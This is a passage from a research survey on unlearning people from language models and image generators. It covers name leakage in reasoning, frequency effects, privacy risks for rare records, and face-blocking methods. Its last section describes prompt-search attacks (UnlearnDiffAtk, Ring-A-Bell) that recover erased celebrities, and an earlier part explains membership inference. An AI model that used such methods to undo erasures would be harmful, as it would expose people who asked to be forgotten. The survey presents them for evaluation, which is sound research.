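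Counting exact phrases can also make a fact seem rarer than it is. One of the low-count books is "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", which appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. The play is far better known as "Othello", so the model was probably trained on the fact many more times than that. Thandiwe Newton's first image count was too low for the same reason. If other low-count books are also better known by shorter titles, the real difference in frequency between the groups is smaller than the table shows.

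The pattern also appears in OLMo, so it is not limited to toy models, but the invented biographies are stronger evidence that frequency is the cause. The researchers assigned the invented people to their groups, whereas Beijing and Oranjestad differ in many ways besides how often they appear.

### Unlearning Elon Musk

Both of these experiments depend on asking about the same fact in a second way. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) goes further by leaving out the person's name. Each question calls the person "the subject" and describes them, for example as the founder of the Boring Company. The model then has to choose which of four other descriptions fits the same person. The wrong options describe people of the same sex, from the same field and a similar period, which makes it harder to find the answer by elimination.

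The researchers mainly targeted Elon Musk. They used 300 questions and answers that named him to make two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, unlearn him. They used three methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. Gradient difference, which builds on gradient ascent, and NPO, a relative of SimNPO, also kept the model close to its original behaviour on the retain set.

They then tested the models on questions that the original models had solved by naming Musk in their written reasoning. One measure is accuracy, for which guessing would give 25%. The other, the latent entity leakage rate, is the share of questions in which the name still appears in the reasoning:

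leakage rate = questions with the person's name in the reasoning / all questions

Both measures start at 100% because of how Maharjan and Liu chose the questions. The last column of the table gives accuracy on similar questions about related people, whom the model should remember.

| Model | Method | Accuracy, Musk | Leakage rate, Musk | Accuracy, related people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Gradient ascent | 58.4% | 93.5% | 76.8% |
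| Qwen3 | Gradient difference | 68.8% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 | NPO | 64.9% | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3 | Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 0% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3 | Gradient difference | 40.0% | 2.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 | NPO | 35.0% | 36.4% | 36.5% |

Qwen3 still named Musk in about nine out of ten cases. In one example, it reasoned from the Boring Company to Musk and then to SolarCity, the right answer. Llama 3 named him much less often, but it had also lost much of its ability to answer questions about other people, so its low leakage rate seems to come more from general damage to the model than from forgetting Musk.

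Maharjan and Liu call this an illusion of forgetting, since Qwen3 appeared to have forgotten Musk when asked about him directly. Their figures support that only in part. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, one measure of direct recall, fell only from 0.31 to 0.27 after gradient ascent and to 0.28 after gradient difference. After NPO it fell to 0.11, but overlap on the retain set fell by nearly the same proportion, from 0.27 to 0.10. The clearest sign of targeted forgetting is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the correct text a lower probability. After NPO it rose from 2.5 to about 2,500 for Musk and from 3.2 to 466 for the retain set.

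The forget set makes the leakage less surprising. Maharjan and Liu told the language model that wrote the set to name the person in every question and answer, so the training covered going from Musk's name to facts about him but never from a description to his name, as the test requires. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports this weakness in current techniques, which fit the wording of their training prompts too closely and carry over poorly to other ways of referring to a person. Adding more prompts often harms what the model knows about related people.

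Maharjan and Liu tested whether Qwen3's reasoning relied on the name by taking 50 questions it had answered correctly and telling it not to mention the name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. It would probably have fallen somewhat under any new instruction, because they had selected only questions the model had answered correctly. A second run with a harmless instruction of similar length would have shown how much of the drop came from losing the name.

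### Lesser-known people in ShadowBench

Maharjan and Liu also used NPO to make Qwen3 unlearn people with different levels of fame. They ranked people in technology, tennis and acting by a score that combines Wikipedia page views (50%), number of references (30%) and article length (20%). The popular group comes from the top tenth in each field. The lesser-known group comes from the bottom tenth but only includes people whose articles have at least 15 sentences, so none of them is a private person.

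| Field | Accuracy, popular | Leakage rate, popular | Accuracy, lesser-known | Leakage rate, lesser-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

After unlearning, Qwen3 usually still named the popular people. It never named the lesser-known ones, but it often matched two descriptions of the same person. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the links between a lesser-known person's attributes survive even when the model can't produce the name. They consider this the greater danger to privacy, because a monitor that searches for names would not detect it.

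Another result fits this account. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) measured how much a single step of gradient ascent changed a model's predictions for different kinds of words. Predictions changed more for proper nouns than for common nouns, which often describe a person's attributes. But the comparison covered only words in the answers, not the names of the people themselves.

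A simpler explanation for the high accuracy on lesser-known people is that many of the correct answers probably come from clues in the descriptions, not from anything the model has learned about the person. Before any unlearning, Maharjan and Liu gave Qwen3 the full set of questions both with and without the person's name, and the name made little difference for lesser-known people. Accuracy was 56.7% either way in technology, rose only from 53.6% to 56.6% with the name in tennis, and was slightly lower with the name in acting. Unlearning would not be expected to remove correct answers that come from clues in the descriptions.

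The leakage rate of 0% is just as hard to interpret, because it shows successful unlearning only if Qwen3 could name these people beforehand. Maharjan and Liu do not give the rate for lesser-known people before unlearning, but they say such people are too thinly represented for the model to reconstruct the name, which suggests it never could. Testing a never-trained reference on the same descriptions would settle both questions.

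The comparison is also small. The result for popular people in technology is identical to the result for Musk, so it appears to cover only him. Maharjan and Liu do not say how many people or questions the other results cover, and the accuracies of 90.0%, 60.0% and 62.5% could come from as few as 10, 5 and 8 questions, respectively. The finding that Qwen3 still names celebrities is fairly solid, but the finding about lesser-known people is closer to a hypothesis.

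### Are frequent facts held with more certainty?

Krishnan and colleagues expected frequent facts to resist unlearning because the model's confidence in them is higher. This is plausible mathematically, because when a model gives a one-token answer probability p, gradient ascent lowers that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 but only 0.001 at 0.999, so an answer with a probability near 1 takes longer to unlearn.

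That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the questions fell at a similar pace for both groups of invented people. The difference appeared in the biographies, which the unlearning did not use.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to measure the difficulty of unlearning a single example. They compared a firmly learned fact to a long-term memory that survives a minor brain injury. Their measure, memory removal difficulty (MRD), adds small random noise δ to the model's weights θ and records how much the log probability P of each token in the text changes:

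MRD = | average over δ of Σₜ (Pₜ(θ) − Pₜ(θ + δ)) / Pₜ(θ) |

Despite the measure's name, a low value means the example is hard to unlearn. Feng and colleagues checked the measure on ten examples at a time and found that those with low values needed more training steps to unlearn.

In a dataset of questions about fictional authors, frequent examples had an MRD of 0.25 and infrequent ones 0.64, which supports the idea that frequency makes knowledge more stable. But the MRD formula adds up the changes over all tokens, so longer texts tend to score higher. The paper's frequent example is a short sentence about an author's birthplace, while its infrequent example is a long sentence about a literary foundation, so length could account for part of the difference.

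Feng and colleagues write that examples with a high initial probability are harder to unlearn, but in their table those examples have an MRD of 0.77, compared with 0.35 for examples with a low one, which suggests they are easier to unlearn. This may be because the formula uses the relative change in log probability. If noise lowers a token's probability from 99% to 98%, its log probability goes from about −0.01 to −0.02, a change of 100%. If noise lowers it from 50% to 49%, the change is only about 3%. The measure therefore makes near-certain answers seem easier to unlearn, so it is poor evidence for or against the role of certainty.

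Frequency also does not fully predict how firmly a model holds a fact. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked what language models learn during ordinary training, found that they forget some facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learn some with ten or fewer.

### Do frequent facts have more wordings?

A fact that appears often usually appears in many wordings, and unlearning one wording may leave the others. The invented biographies can't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. Krishnan and colleagues drew new wordings for each person in the high-count group, so the model saw about ten versions of each of their biographies but only one version for each person in the low-count group. A fairer test of repetition would train the model on ten identical copies of each biography in one group and ten different versions of each biography in another.

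Training on a fact in several wordings could make it harder or easier to unlearn. The model might gain more ways to retrieve the fact, some of which survive when unlearning blocks the others. Or it might store the fact in a more general form, so unlearning one wording would carry over to the rest. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) argues that researchers often overlook how the training data present a fact when they judge how hard it is to unlearn.

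Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for the first possibility in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They fine-tuned language models on questions and answers and paraphrases of them, then used eight methods to unlearn only the originals. With most methods, the models still answered the paraphrased questions better than they had before fine-tuning. The originals were also harder to unlearn when the training data had included paraphrases. But each paraphrase also repeats the same content, so this experiment does not separate the effect of wording from that of repetition either.

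What a model forgets about a person depends heavily on the forget set, the list of examples it is meant to unlearn. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites earlier work in which methods meant to remove everything about a person still mostly removed the listed examples. Someone could list nearly every statement about a private person with one short biography online, but nobody could do that for a celebrity.

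### Do frequent people have more links to other facts?

Famous people are connected to many other people, companies and events. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such links make a fact harder to unlearn. The researchers invented contracts between companies with random names, such as Empblq LLC, so that the contracts could not already be in any model's training data. They then fine-tuned three language models on 20 questions about each contract.

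Qiu and colleagues count a contract's links by adding up both parties' contracts and subtracting one, because the contract they share would otherwise be counted twice. Company A had eight contracts, including one with company B and one with company C. B had seven contracts and C had only the one with A. The contract between A and B therefore has 8 + 7 − 1 = 14 links, and the one between A and C has 8 + 1 − 1 = 8.

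To judge the result, they combined forgetting and retention in a deviation score:

deviation = 100 · √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

Here "forget" and "retain" measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on each set, from 0 to 1. A perfect score is 0. For Llama 2, gradient difference left an overlap of 0.654 on the contract between A and B and 0.944 on the retained contracts, for a score of 65.6. For the contract between A and C, the overlaps were 0.283 and 0.920, for a score of 29.4.

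| Method, on Llama 2 | Contract with 14 links | Contract with 8 links |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 54.4 | 33.1 |
| Gradient difference | 65.6 | 29.4 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to the original model | 70.3 | 54.6 |
| DPO (preference-based) | 31.6 | 25.1 |
| NPO (preference-based) | 39.8 | 37.8 |

The contract with more links was harder to unlearn in 14 of 15 comparisons across three models and five methods. A second experiment varied the number of contracts among ten companies. With gradient ascent on Llama 2, the score rose from 43.0 with nine contracts to 57.6 with 45.

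Every person in the invented biographies had the same six kinds of fact, so a difference in the number of links can't explain why the frequent group was harder to unlearn. The contract between A and B was also harder to unlearn, and a difference in how often each fact appeared can't explain that, because every contract had the same number of questions. Repetition (or rewording) and links therefore both seem to matter. However, a company with more contracts is also named more often in the data, so the contract result could reflect the number of mentions rather than the links. For people, the two would normally rise together.

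Qiu and colleagues also added friendships, collaborations and other relationships between some of the 200 fictional authors in a dataset. Authors with more connections were harder to unlearn from Llama 2 with every method, but only by 2 to 6 points, a much smaller effect than for companies.

Their attempt to extend the finding to real names is even weaker. They put Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare into the invented contracts and found Goldman Sachs harder to unlearn in 12 of 15 comparisons. They chose these names because Goldman Sachs had 1.5 times as many web search results as Shakespeare. But Goldman Sachs is also a much more natural party to a sales contract, and the models were unlearning an invented contract, not what they had already learned about either name.

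Preference-based methods were less sensitive to links in the first experiment, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that they may be more reliable for connected data. But the main tests measured only how the model answered questions. DPO teaches the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and refusal training had much the same effect on questions about the invented people while leaving their biographies almost intact in the model. A method can therefore look reliable on these tests because it suppresses every answer equally well.

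The experiments so far do not show how much each factor contributes. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built for research on memorization, could help separate them. Its developers trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on two amounts of data, with and without inserted texts. For six more models, they inserted the texts only during certain parts of training, so researchers could also test whether it matters how recently a model was last trained on text about a person.

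### What carries over to faces

Incomplete forget sets are also a problem for images. Xu and colleagues trained small image classifiers on data that included a target picture and altered versions of it, then retrained them from scratch without the target. They used a reconstruction method to recover training images from the weights. When the altered versions had stayed in the data, the recovered image still closely resembled the deleted one. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Data Duplication* that retraining can fail to remove a picture's influence while a copy remains.

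Deleting some photographs of a person from the training data achieves little if others stay, and it is hard to find the uncaptioned pictures of a famous person such as Abraham Lincoln.

The gap between two ways of asking probably also exists in image generators. Refusal training resembles an erasure method that maps a name to "middle aged man", since both teach a new response to the old prompt and may leave the rest of the knowledge in place. In either case, a test that uses only the name would miss any knowledge that remains. The leakage of Musk's name also resembles the way a description such as "CEO of Tesla" can point an image generator's text encoder toward him. But an ordinary image generator doesn't write out its reasoning, so it has no direct equivalent of the leakage rate.

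A fact seems harder to unlearn from a language model when it has more links to other facts. Links may even have the opposite effect in image generators. Group photographs can keep a generator from learning a person's face at all, as with Cacee Cobb, so there may be little to erase.

The size of the frequency effect does not carry over between language models and image generators. Gradient ascent on an answer is a different operation from rewriting the weights that connect a name to a face. UCE and MACE erased ten celebrities almost equally well. An image can also partly resemble a person, whereas a model's answer about someone's employer is either right or wrong.

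The biography experiment could be repeated with images. Verma and colleagues have already fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chosen numbers of pictures of the same ten people, and researchers could erase those people from each version of the model with the same settings. Comparing the same person at several counts would rule out differences in looks or in how unusual the name is. The counts would have to be higher than the original 50 to 800 pictures, because likeness was still improving over that range. The invented people were a good test because the models seemed to know both groups equally well before unlearning, so the faces would also need to start out equally recognizable.

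## Why unlearning can fail people who appear rarely

Unlearning can fail people who appear rarely in training data, even though Krishnan and colleagues found that language models unlearn rarely repeated facts more easily than often-repeated ones. A single unusual record can leave a clear trace in a model, and a private person usually can't see what the model has learned about them. Some image generators can also work from a photograph to draw a person who never appeared in their training data.

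### Unusual records and average scores

Researchers usually test unlearning on a random sample of the training data. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025, first released in December 2024), Wei, Li and colleagues argue that this hides the people most at risk. They use "minority" to mean any part of the data that shares an uncommon value, whether or not it is a demographic group.

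The main example is a collection of 535,703 emails from Enron. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in it, while 484, the code for Allentown, appears once. A random 1% of the emails has a one-in-a-hundred chance of including the Allentown number, and even then one email would hardly change the average score.

The researchers fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, on some of the emails and then made the models unlearn 1% of them. In the random case, they chose these emails at random. In the canary case, they used the same emails but changed the area codes to 484 before training, so only the area code could explain a difference in results between the two cases. In the minority case, they chose real emails with the least common area codes.

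To measure what was left, they used membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a text was in the training data. The simplest version relies on how well the model predicts the text. Its AUC shows how well it separates emails in the forget set from emails that the model never saw. The researchers compared the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set:

leakage = (AUC for unlearned model − AUC for retrained model) / AUC for retrained model

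If the two AUCs are 0.60 and 0.50, the leakage is 0.2. Perfect unlearning would give 0. A negative value means the attack ranks the emails lower than it would with a retrained model, which can also reveal that someone tried to remove them. The table shows the leakage for GPT-2 under the simplest attack.

| Method | What it does | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
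| Random labels | Trains on the forget set with random words as the answers | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 |
| EUk | Retrains the last layers from scratch on retained emails | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| CFk | Trains the last layers further on retained emails | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.337 |
| Gradient ascent | Makes the forget set less likely | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| NegGrad+ | Adds ordinary training on retained emails to gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
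| SCRUB | Moves away from the original model on the forget set and stays close to it elsewhere | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |
| Langevin | Adds noise during both training and unlearning | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

With every method, the unusual emails leaked more than the random ones. Wei and colleagues report at least 20% more leakage in most of their tests, which also covered two other attacks, as well as email domains and the years of court judgments. Most of the exceptions involved Llama 2. Gradient ascent overshot on that model, giving leakage of −0.562 for the random emails and −0.430 for the unusual ones, so the random emails were more exposed because their score was further from zero.

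Much of the gap existed before any unlearning. In the original GPT-2 model, canaries leaked 49% more than random emails. Gradient ascent removed about half of the leakage for both, while EUk removed 86% for random emails and 72% for canaries. The study's evidence that models memorize unusual emails more strongly is clearer than its evidence that unlearning works less well on them, but either effect leaves the people in those emails more exposed.

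In the canary test, about a hundred of the 10,000 emails in GPT-2's training set contained the area code 484, so some of the extra leakage may come from the model learning this code rather than memorizing individual emails. The minority emails avoid most of this problem, but they may differ from the others in more than their area codes.

Langevin unlearning offered the best balance between limiting leakage and keeping the model useful. However, it requires adding noise during the original training, so a developer can't apply it to a model trained without that noise.

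These results are compatible with the finding that frequent facts are harder to unlearn. Krishnan and colleagues varied how often a person's biography appeared and tested whether the model could still complete it. Wei and colleagues treated each person as a single record, varied how unusual the record was, and tested whether an attacker could tell that it had been in the training data.

A record can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose a model not trained on a certain email gives its code, 713, a probability of 0.25, and training on the email raises this to 0.30. For an email with the code 484, training raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The logarithm of the probability rises by 0.18 for the common code and by 4.6 for the rare one, so the rare code leaves a much clearer trace. But the model would still output it only about once in a hundred attempts, so a test of the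 model's outputs would probably miss it.

The closest evidence for image generators is that Imagen reproduced unusual images that appeared only once in its training data. The erasure tests on celebrities don't cover such images.

When members of one group ask to be forgotten more often than others, unlearning can also harm members who didn't ask, by distorting what a model predicts about them. Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, using invented people and models that process both images and text. If most requests come from wealthy older people, for example, the model may start to associate age with having less money. The unlearning method SimNPO left a gap of 25.2 between groups, on a scale where 0 means that predictions don't depend on a trait such as age. The researchers' own method left a gap of 6.4 and forgot about as much.

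### When a request doesn't match what the model has learned

A person who wants to be forgotten can list facts about themselves, but they can't see which of those facts are in the model. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the list doesn't match what the model learned. They trained a language model on ten questions and answers about each of 20 invented authors and then used gradient ascent with two kinds of request. The incomplete request listed five of the ten facts, and the overbroad request listed the same five plus five that the model had never seen. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

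| Facts | Before unlearning | After the incomplete request | After the overbroad request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not listed | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Unlearning half of what the model knew about a person barely affected the other half. After the incomplete request, the model had forgotten the unlisted facts only slightly more than facts about other authors, so the loss reflects general damage to the model.

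The overbroad request removed the listed facts roughly as well as the incomplete one but did much more damage to facts about other people. But the damage to the model's answers was smaller than these probabilities suggest. For the other authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.640 after the incomplete request and 0.609 after the overbroad one.

To explain the damage, Kim and colleagues estimated how one step of unlearning affects any other set of facts D:

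change in loss on D ≈ η · (g_F · g_D)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_F and g_D are the gradients for the forget set and for D, the directions of weight change that raise the loss on each set fastest. When the model had learned the listed facts, their gradient overlapped little with the gradient for other authors. The overlap was much greater for facts it had never learned. Kim and colleagues reason that the model has nothing specific to remove for those facts, so the update changes weights that it uses for everyone. Gradient ascent also makes the largest updates for answers to which the model assigns low probability, which tend to include the ones it never learned.

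Both mistakes seem more likely for a private person than for a film star. A model has probably learned most of a star's official biography, but a private person's list may consist mainly of facts that were never in the training data and leave out the one old web page that was. The experiment did not vary how often the authors appeared, so it doesn't measure this difference.

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS, a method that builds the forget set by prompting the model for information about the person. It breaks the answers into small statements, such as one linking a person to a university by the relation "studied at", and prompts the model for more details about each one. It then keeps the statements that the model repeats consistently and turns them into questions for unlearning.

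The consistency check is useful for people who appear rarely in the training data, because models often invent facts about them, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. But the check may discard a real fact that the model produces only occasionally. It can also keep a false statement that the model always repeats, although the person may well want that statement removed.

### When the training data are gone

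A developer may have deleted the training data by the time a request arrives. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no method can always match retraining if it has only the finished model and the examples to forget.

Suppose a program learns the pass mark of an exam by storing the lowest passing score in its data. In one dataset the passing scores are 50, 52 and 70, and in another they are 50, 68 and 70, so the program stores 50 both times. If the student who scored 50 asks to be forgotten, retraining without that score would give 52 for the first dataset and 68 for the second. An unlearning method receives the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't reliably give the right answer in both.

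If two students had scored 50, deleting one of their records would have changed nothing. The difficulty arises in this example because no other record has the same effect, which is more likely when a record is unusual.

Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model would have to store to avoid this problem. For a learner like this one, with n examples drawn from N possible values, ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits about the data. To handle any request to delete up to m examples, where m is at most half of n, the model needs on the order of m times as much. These results concern simple learners and guarantees that hold for every possible dataset. Large generative models store far more than one number, so the proof doesn't mean that unlearning must fail for them.

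With images, the person can at least supply a new photograph. De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*, tested whether one photograph is enough. They trained classifiers to recognize facial attributes or estimate age, then tried to make the classifiers forget everything learned from certain people's pictures. The unlearning method received one photograph of each of these people, which had not been used in training.

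MetaUnlearn requires preparation while the training data still exist. The developer simulates many unlearning requests, each with one photograph per person, and trains a small network to produce a loss that makes the classifier treat those people's other pictures as unfamiliar. After deleting the data, the developer can answer a real request with a single training step.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten people's training pictures, where a successful method would match the retrained classifier. Bad Teacher, an existing method that had access to all the training data, serves as a comparison. CelebA-HQ contains pictures of celebrities, and MUFAC contains family photographs.

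| Test | Original | Retrained | MetaUnlearn, one photo each | Bad Teacher, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, 20 people | 83.0% | 78.6% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| CelebA-HQ, 50 people | 83.8% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| MUFAC, 5 people | 99.3% | 70.0% | 98.5% | 67.3% |
| MUFAC, 10 people | 99.7% | 76.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% |

Unlearning methods achieved little when given only one photograph of the person. Even full access to the data barely helped on CelebA-HQ, but it made a large difference on MUFAC. De Min and colleagues think MUFAC is difficult because its pictures can show the same person as a baby and as a teenager. On CelebA-HQ, they also found that methods fell further short of retraining when the supplied photograph looked less like the person's training pictures.

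A private person whose only pictures in the data come from a wedding 15 years ago could face the same problem. However, the study tested classifiers and did not compare people who had few training pictures with people who had many.

### Shared names

A private person may share a name with someone far more famous. If the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan asked a developer to erase his name from an image generator, the edit would mainly remove the basketball player's face. Any pictures of the researcher that the model had learned under a different description might be unaffected. Adding a job or a city to the name helps only if the training captions also included that detail.

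A face can identify someone more precisely than a name, but a model may also identify people in other ways. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) presents a benchmark for models that process text and images. Its nine tasks include finding a personal detail from a name, face or fingerprint; identifying someone from a record with the name hidden; matching two photographs of the same person; and working out who someone is from their relationships. An unlearning request that gives only a name may miss several of these ways of identifying someone.

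### Generators that work from a photograph

The image generators discussed so far draw a person from a text prompt. Some newer ones take a photograph of the person as input, and for these it matters much less how often the person appeared in the training data.

Arc2Face, which builds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, is one example. *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, 2026) explains that a face-recognition network first turns the photograph into a vector of 512 numbers. The software adds zeros to extend it to 768 numbers, the length of a word's vector in the text encoder, and inserts it into a fixed prompt that asks for a photo of a person. The model then generates the image as it would from a name. Other generators, such as FastComposer and PhotoMaker, combine the photograph with a written prompt, so a user can place the person in a new scene.

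Unlike a name, a face vector already describes the face. Once a generator has learned from many people how these vectors relate to faces, it can draw someone who wasn't in its training data.

A generator that was never trained on a person could still draw them from a photograph. If forgetting means matching that generator, a model could forget someone completely and still produce their face. Methods for "identity unlearning" in these generators therefore aim instead to block one face while leaving everyone else's intact.

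GUIDE, from 2024, introduced this task for a GAN, an older type of generator that turns a vector into an image in one pass. It starts from one photograph, finds the vector that reproduces the face, and chooses a replacement on the opposite side of the average face:

replacement = average − d · (face − average) / ‖face − average‖

If the average is (0, 0), the face is (3, 4) and the distance d is 10, the replacement is (−6, −8). GUIDE then trains the generator to draw the replacement whenever it receives the person's vector or one close to it. *SUGAR* (2025) instead trains a small model to choose a suitable replacement for each person.

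*LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps GUIDE's replacement but leaves the original generator unchanged. It adds small modules that shift the face in small steps, so it trains 1.5 million weights instead of 28.2 million. The researchers tested both methods on pictures from the generator's training data and on celebrity pictures from a different dataset. The table shows the face similarity between images made from the same vector before and after unlearning.

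| Method | Picture from the training data | Picture from another dataset | Other photographs of the same celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| LEGATO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

GUIDE and LEGATO both blocked faces from outside the training data at least as well as faces from inside it. This fits the idea that frequency stops mattering once the generator receives the face directly, although the study did not compare different numbers of images. The block was weaker for photographs that the methods had not used. When Chen and colleagues blocked three people, similarity for these photographs rose to 0.47 with GUIDE but only to 0.20 with LEGATO.

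### Blocking a face in a diffusion model

PIU does something similar in Arc2Face. It looks for another person, called the anchor, whose face vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to that of the person to block. A much closer anchor would leave too much of the likeness, and a very distant one could distort the image. PIU then trains the denoising network toward this target:

target = ε\*(anchor) − η · [ε\*(person) − ε\*(anchor)]

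As in ESD, the η term pushes the image away from the person, but PIU starts from the anchor's prediction instead of the prediction without a prompt. A second loss keeps predictions for other people close to the original ones. PIU changes only about 4% of the network's weights, in the cross-attention layers that best distinguish one person from another.

The push away from the person was essential. In a smaller test on ten people, training the network to copy the anchor without this push left a face similarity of 0.56 to the blocked person. Adding the push lowered the similarity to 0.30.

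The main test blocked 50 people, one at a time. The table shows how closely the generated faces resembled the real person, for both the blocked people and others.

| Method | Blocked person | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| SISS, built to remove particular training images | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| WID, an earlier method for blocking faces | 0.32 | 0.44 |
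| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 |

UCE had worked well on celebrities' names but failed here. A likely reason is that a name gives the model much the same vector each time, while every photograph of a person gives a slightly different one. PIU addresses this by training on random blends of vectors from several photographs.

PIU's score of 0.31 is well above 0, partly because the anchor resembles the person a little. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose faces that Arc2Face had seen in training, so that a failure to draw someone would result from the unlearning. The test therefore doesn't show how well PIU blocks a person who was never in the data.

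*IREU* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) changes only the encoder that reads the photograph. It uses face-swapping software to put someone else's face into the same picture, then compares the encoder's output for the two versions. It treats the 40% of output numbers that differ most as describing identity and trains the encoder to shift them for the blocked person. It keeps the encoder's output for other people almost unchanged.

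In FastComposer, the similarity between the generated face and the input photograph fell to 0.01 when IREU blocked one person and 0.02 when it blocked five. For photographs of the blocked people that IREU had not used, the similarity was 0.15 in both cases, while for other people it stayed above 0.5. When 54 volunteers compared images from before and after blocking, they judged that the images showed the same person in 7% of cases with one person blocked and 12.5% with five. With BIA, an earlier method, they did so in 28% and 59% of cases.

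The altered encoder also worked in PhotoMaker without further training. But as with TEA, anyone with a copy of the original encoder can put it back. Shi and colleagues tested at most five people at once, and a developer would need a photograph of everyone who asked to be blocked. An ordinary generator poses a related problem, because a user can fine-tune it on a few photographs of someone who was not in its training data.

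### Meta's Muse Image

In July 2026, Meta withdrew a feature that had made it easy to use other people's photographs in this way. The feature was part of Muse Image, an image generator Meta had launched on July 7. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to include that person's likeness in an image. Instagram did not notify the person, and anyone who objected had to opt out.

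Privacy advocates, a talent agency and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA criticized Meta's AI image feature. The union called for "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). Meta had told Axios that the feature had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people, but removed it on July 10.

The generator stayed available. The updated version of Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) still suggests combining a selfie with a vacation photo to make a postcard. Removing the feature took away a convenient source of other people's pictures, but the generator still works with any photograph a user uploads.

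## Recovering an erased person without retraining the model

Researchers can test whether an erased face is gone by looking for an input that brings it back. A recovery attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and can search over the wording of the prompt, the text vectors that reach the denoising network or the random starting noise, all of which affect the image. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a classifier recognizes the erased person in the output.

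The searches differ in how much information they can add to the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a wording attack can usually choose only a few tokens, while a new word vector has 768 numbers. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture the model turns it into. A search over that many numbers could supply the face itself, so recovering the face this way is weaker evidence that it was still in the weights, and failing to recover it is stronger evidence that it is gone.

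### Searching over wording

Anyone who can enter prompts and see the resulting images can carry out the simplest wording attacks. White-box attacks also use the model's weights to work out which changes of wording would help recover the person. One of them, UnlearnDiffAtk, looks for wording that helps the erased model remove the noise from a picture of the person. Another, P4D, also needs the original model, because it looks for wording that makes the erased model predict the same noise as the original does for the person's name.

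A few tokens can carry little information about one particular face. If they make the erased model generate a face that a classifier recognizes as the erased person, most of the likeness must come from the weights, and the erasure has only blocked some of the prompts that produce it. Failing to find such tokens is less informative, because other wording might still work.

Farashah and colleagues attacked models from which six methods had each erased the same ten celebrities, including Angelina Jolie, Anne Hathaway and Adam Driver. One of the methods, GLoCE, adds small modules to the denoising network that switch on for an erased person, and another, DES, retrains the text encoder. The table shows the success rates of two wording attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk on 50 images per method and Ring-A-Bell on 250.

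| Method | Part of the generator it changes | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network | 92% | 16% |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 76% | 8.4% |
| GLoCE | Denoising network | 38% | 14% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 6% | 0% |
| DES | Text encoder | 6% | 1.2% |
| TEA | Text encoder | 4% | 0.8% |

Some of these methods looked much more thorough when tested with ordinary prompts. With GLoCE, the ten celebrities were recognizable in 5.2% of images from ordinary prompts but in 38% under UnlearnDiffAtk. ESD had often produced images with no face at all for the erased names, but the attack brought back a recognizable celebrity in 46 of 50 images, so the missing faces did not mean the model had lost the ability to draw these people.

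The three methods that change the text encoder did best, but the differences among them are tiny, since 4% is two images and 6% is three. Their low scores also don't show that the faces are gone, because both attacks send their wording through the altered encoder, which no longer gives the denoising network the information it needs to draw the person. TEA scored 4% without changing the denoising network, so a model can score that low even when the network keeps everything it learned about the person.

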